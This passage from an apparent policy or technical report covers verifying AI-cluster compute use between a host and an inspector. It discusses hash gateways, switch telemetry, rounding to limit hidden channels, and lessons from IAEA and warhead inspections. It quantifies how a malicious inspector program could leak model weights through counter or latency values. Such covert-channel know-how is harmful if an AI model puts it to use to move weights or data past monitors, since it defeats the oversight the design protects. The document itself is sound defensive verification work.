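3. A device that the host controls receives the hashes and sends them on at regular times. This removes any message hidden in their timing or in properties of the light.
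4. Another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the inspector's processor, which checks that the host has not altered the hashes.

The parts that both sides have to trust are simple. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* explains that one kind of splitter is two glass strands fused together, with no transistors or software to inspect.

The gateway also needs random numbers. Some header fields, such as the first sequence number of a TCP connection, must be unpredictable, or an outsider could hijack the connection. If one side chose these numbers alone, it could hide messages in them. So each side chooses a number and sends the other a hash of it. Once both have received the hashes, they reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two. Neither side can control the result, because each commits to its own number before learning the other's. The devices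 do this in advance, so packets do not have to wait.

Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the design in software at about 39 megabits per second, but have not yet tested it in hardware. Cankaya points out that a small leak would also remain, because the inspector's device could give a wrong answer on purpose and the resulting failure would convey one bit. The two sides would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate.

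### Does the method work for switch reports?

The host can check the gateway's hashes because it keeps the data they were computed from. For 100,000 GPUs serving a chatbot, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this data would total at most 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fit on disks costing about €22.5 million. Inside the cluster, however, 100,000 network cards at full speed send 10 petabytes per second, enough to fill the same disks in about two minutes.

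The host therefore cannot store the packets and recompute the switch reports later, so it has to calculate its own figures as the packets pass. For byte counts, it can use its network cards, which count the same traffic as the switch ports at the other end of the cable. The host can rely on these cards, although the inspector cannot, because this check looks for false reports from the inspector's program.

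| Measurement | Can the host check it? |
|---|---|
| Bytes through a server-facing port | Yes, apart from small differences in timing |
| Route under MRC | Yes, from the packet header and static tables |
| Route under adaptive routing | Only whether the route was possible |
| Hop latency and queue occupancy | Only whether the value is plausible |

A malicious program could hide data in the small differences between counter readings. As calculated earlier, two devices that read their counters one microsecond apart can disagree by 12,500 bytes on a busy 100-gigabit link. The program could choose any value within that range, so each reading could carry about 13.6 bits. With a million server-facing ports and one reading per second, it could send the inspector 14 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under a week. The model's weights may well pass through these switches,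 for example when new weights are sent to the generating chips during reinforcement learning.

Rounding solves most of this problem. If the reports give running totals in steps of 10 megabytes, a timing difference changes the reported value only when the true total is very close to the next step. That happens in about one reading in 800, so the hidden channel shrinks to about 1,300 bits per second, and the same model would take almost 200 years to send. The inspector can still detect small amounts of traffic, because they add up. In the earlier example of training with little communication, each card's 3 megabits per second, spread over eight ports, would move every port's total up a step in less than four minutes.

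Delays are much harder to make safe. If the host could check a hop latency only to within 256 nanoseconds, each value could hide one byte. Reports on one packet in 100,000 could then smuggle out a terabyte in under four hours. For the same reason, Cankaya's system overview leaves timestamps out of network taps' messages and has both sides note when each message arrives.

Authentication codes create a similar problem, because a host without the inspector's key cannot tell a correct code from a hidden message. A digital signature is safer if the method allows only one valid signature for each report. The coin-flip method could also supply the random numbers that select packets or links for checking.

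The method therefore transfers well to rounded byte counts, but poorly to queues and delays. Some inspectors would still want finer counts to distinguish training from serving. These finer counts could stay in the building, in the kind of auditing environment Cankaya proposes. At least three separate computers would analyze the same data, including one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. A result could leave only if all the computers agreed on it.

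### What nuclear inspectors do

Nuclear inspections involve the same conflict between evidence and secrecy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It sometimes shares measuring equipment with a plant's operator, which avoids installing everything twice. The IAEA's head of safeguards must approve each arrangement, and specialists must analyze the weaknesses of the equipment as the two sides will use it, even if the agency has already approved that type of instrument. When shared equipment falls short of the requirements, the parties agree on additional measures for that case.

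A host's switches, if used for telemetry, would be shared equipment of this kind. By the IAEA's standard, inspectors would have to approve the switch model and also study the settings and cabling in each cluster. Random optical taps could serve as the additional measure. The IAEA also wants to take part early in a facility's design, which for a data center would mean before the host orders its switches and lays its fiber.

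Inspecting warheads is more delicate because the measurements are secret. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) describes an information barrier as technology and procedures that prevent the release of classified information while helping inspectors assess the host's declaration. The host certifies that the equipment will not reveal secrets, and the inspector authenticates the equipment and its results. Each task is fairly easy alone, but the two conflict because each side wants to be the last to handle the equipment.

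One such system, CIVET, runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect. It analyzes radiation measurements from a warhead and shows the inspectors only a positive or negative result. Scher and Thiergart's proposal for slow links could use a similar barrier for network traffic. With 128 groups of chips, the barrier would read 256 counters and report only whether each had stayed below the limit, so a daily report would give the inspector at most 256 bits.

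Experts from the United Kingdom and Norway have practiced inspections together. According to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, a 2010 exercise examined how the host's security and safety measures affect an inspection, and it showed that these requirements are essential to developing verification technology and procedures. Engineers therefore need to know the host's rules before they finish designing a device. In a data center, such rules might determine who may open a rack during a training run or which devices may enter the building. The exercise was easier than an inspection between rivals would be, because the two countries are allies.

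The electronics are also hard to trust. Cankaya writes that arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that both sides could trust, and have failed with anything more complex than extremely minimal chips. A switch chip is far more complex than those.

### Who carries which risk

The host and the inspector could divide ownership in three ways.

| Risk | Inspector's code on the host's switch | Sealed switch that the inspector owns | Host's own reports, with later audits |
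|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Host: a bug can affect all traffic through the switch | Host: it cannot repair the switch alone | Host: little more than in normal operation |
| Loss of secrets | Host: it can review the code and check the reports | Host: equipment it does not control handles its data | Host: low, if it sends only agreed figures |
| False reports | Inspector: the host controls the hardware and drivers | Inspector: low, while the seals hold | Inspector: high until an audit |
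| Traffic on hidden cables | Inspector | Inspector | Inspector |

Running the inspector's code on the host's switch serves neither side well. The host takes on a new risk of outages and leaks, and the inspector still has to trust equipment that the host administers. Using a telemetry function from the switch vendor instead would mainly reduce the risk of outages.

A sealed switch gives the inspector the strongest evidence. It would suit the slow links between groups of chips, where a failure would interrupt a chatbot's answers rather than a large training run. A second sealed switch could take over if the first failed. On the main training network, the host would have to depend on a rival government for urgent repairs. The switch would also handle gradients and possibly model weights, so the host would have to monitor every connection through which they might leave.

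Self-reporting is the easiest arrangement for a host to accept, and it fits a method that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The host records what its chips did, and the inspector verifies parts of the record, for example by having some of the work repeated in a data center that both sides trust. The host then has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. If 10,000 chips run for 30 days and the inspector can account for 95% of their time, 360,000 chip-hours remain. At 400 trillion operations per second per chip, that allows about 5 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth of a 10²⁵-operation training run.

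Byte counts from the switches could support the register by showing which groups of chips exchanged data. The host would commit to these counts every hour and reveal those the inspector selected to compare with measurements from optical taps. The inspector would risk receiving false reports between audits, but the host would not have to run foreign code on its switches.
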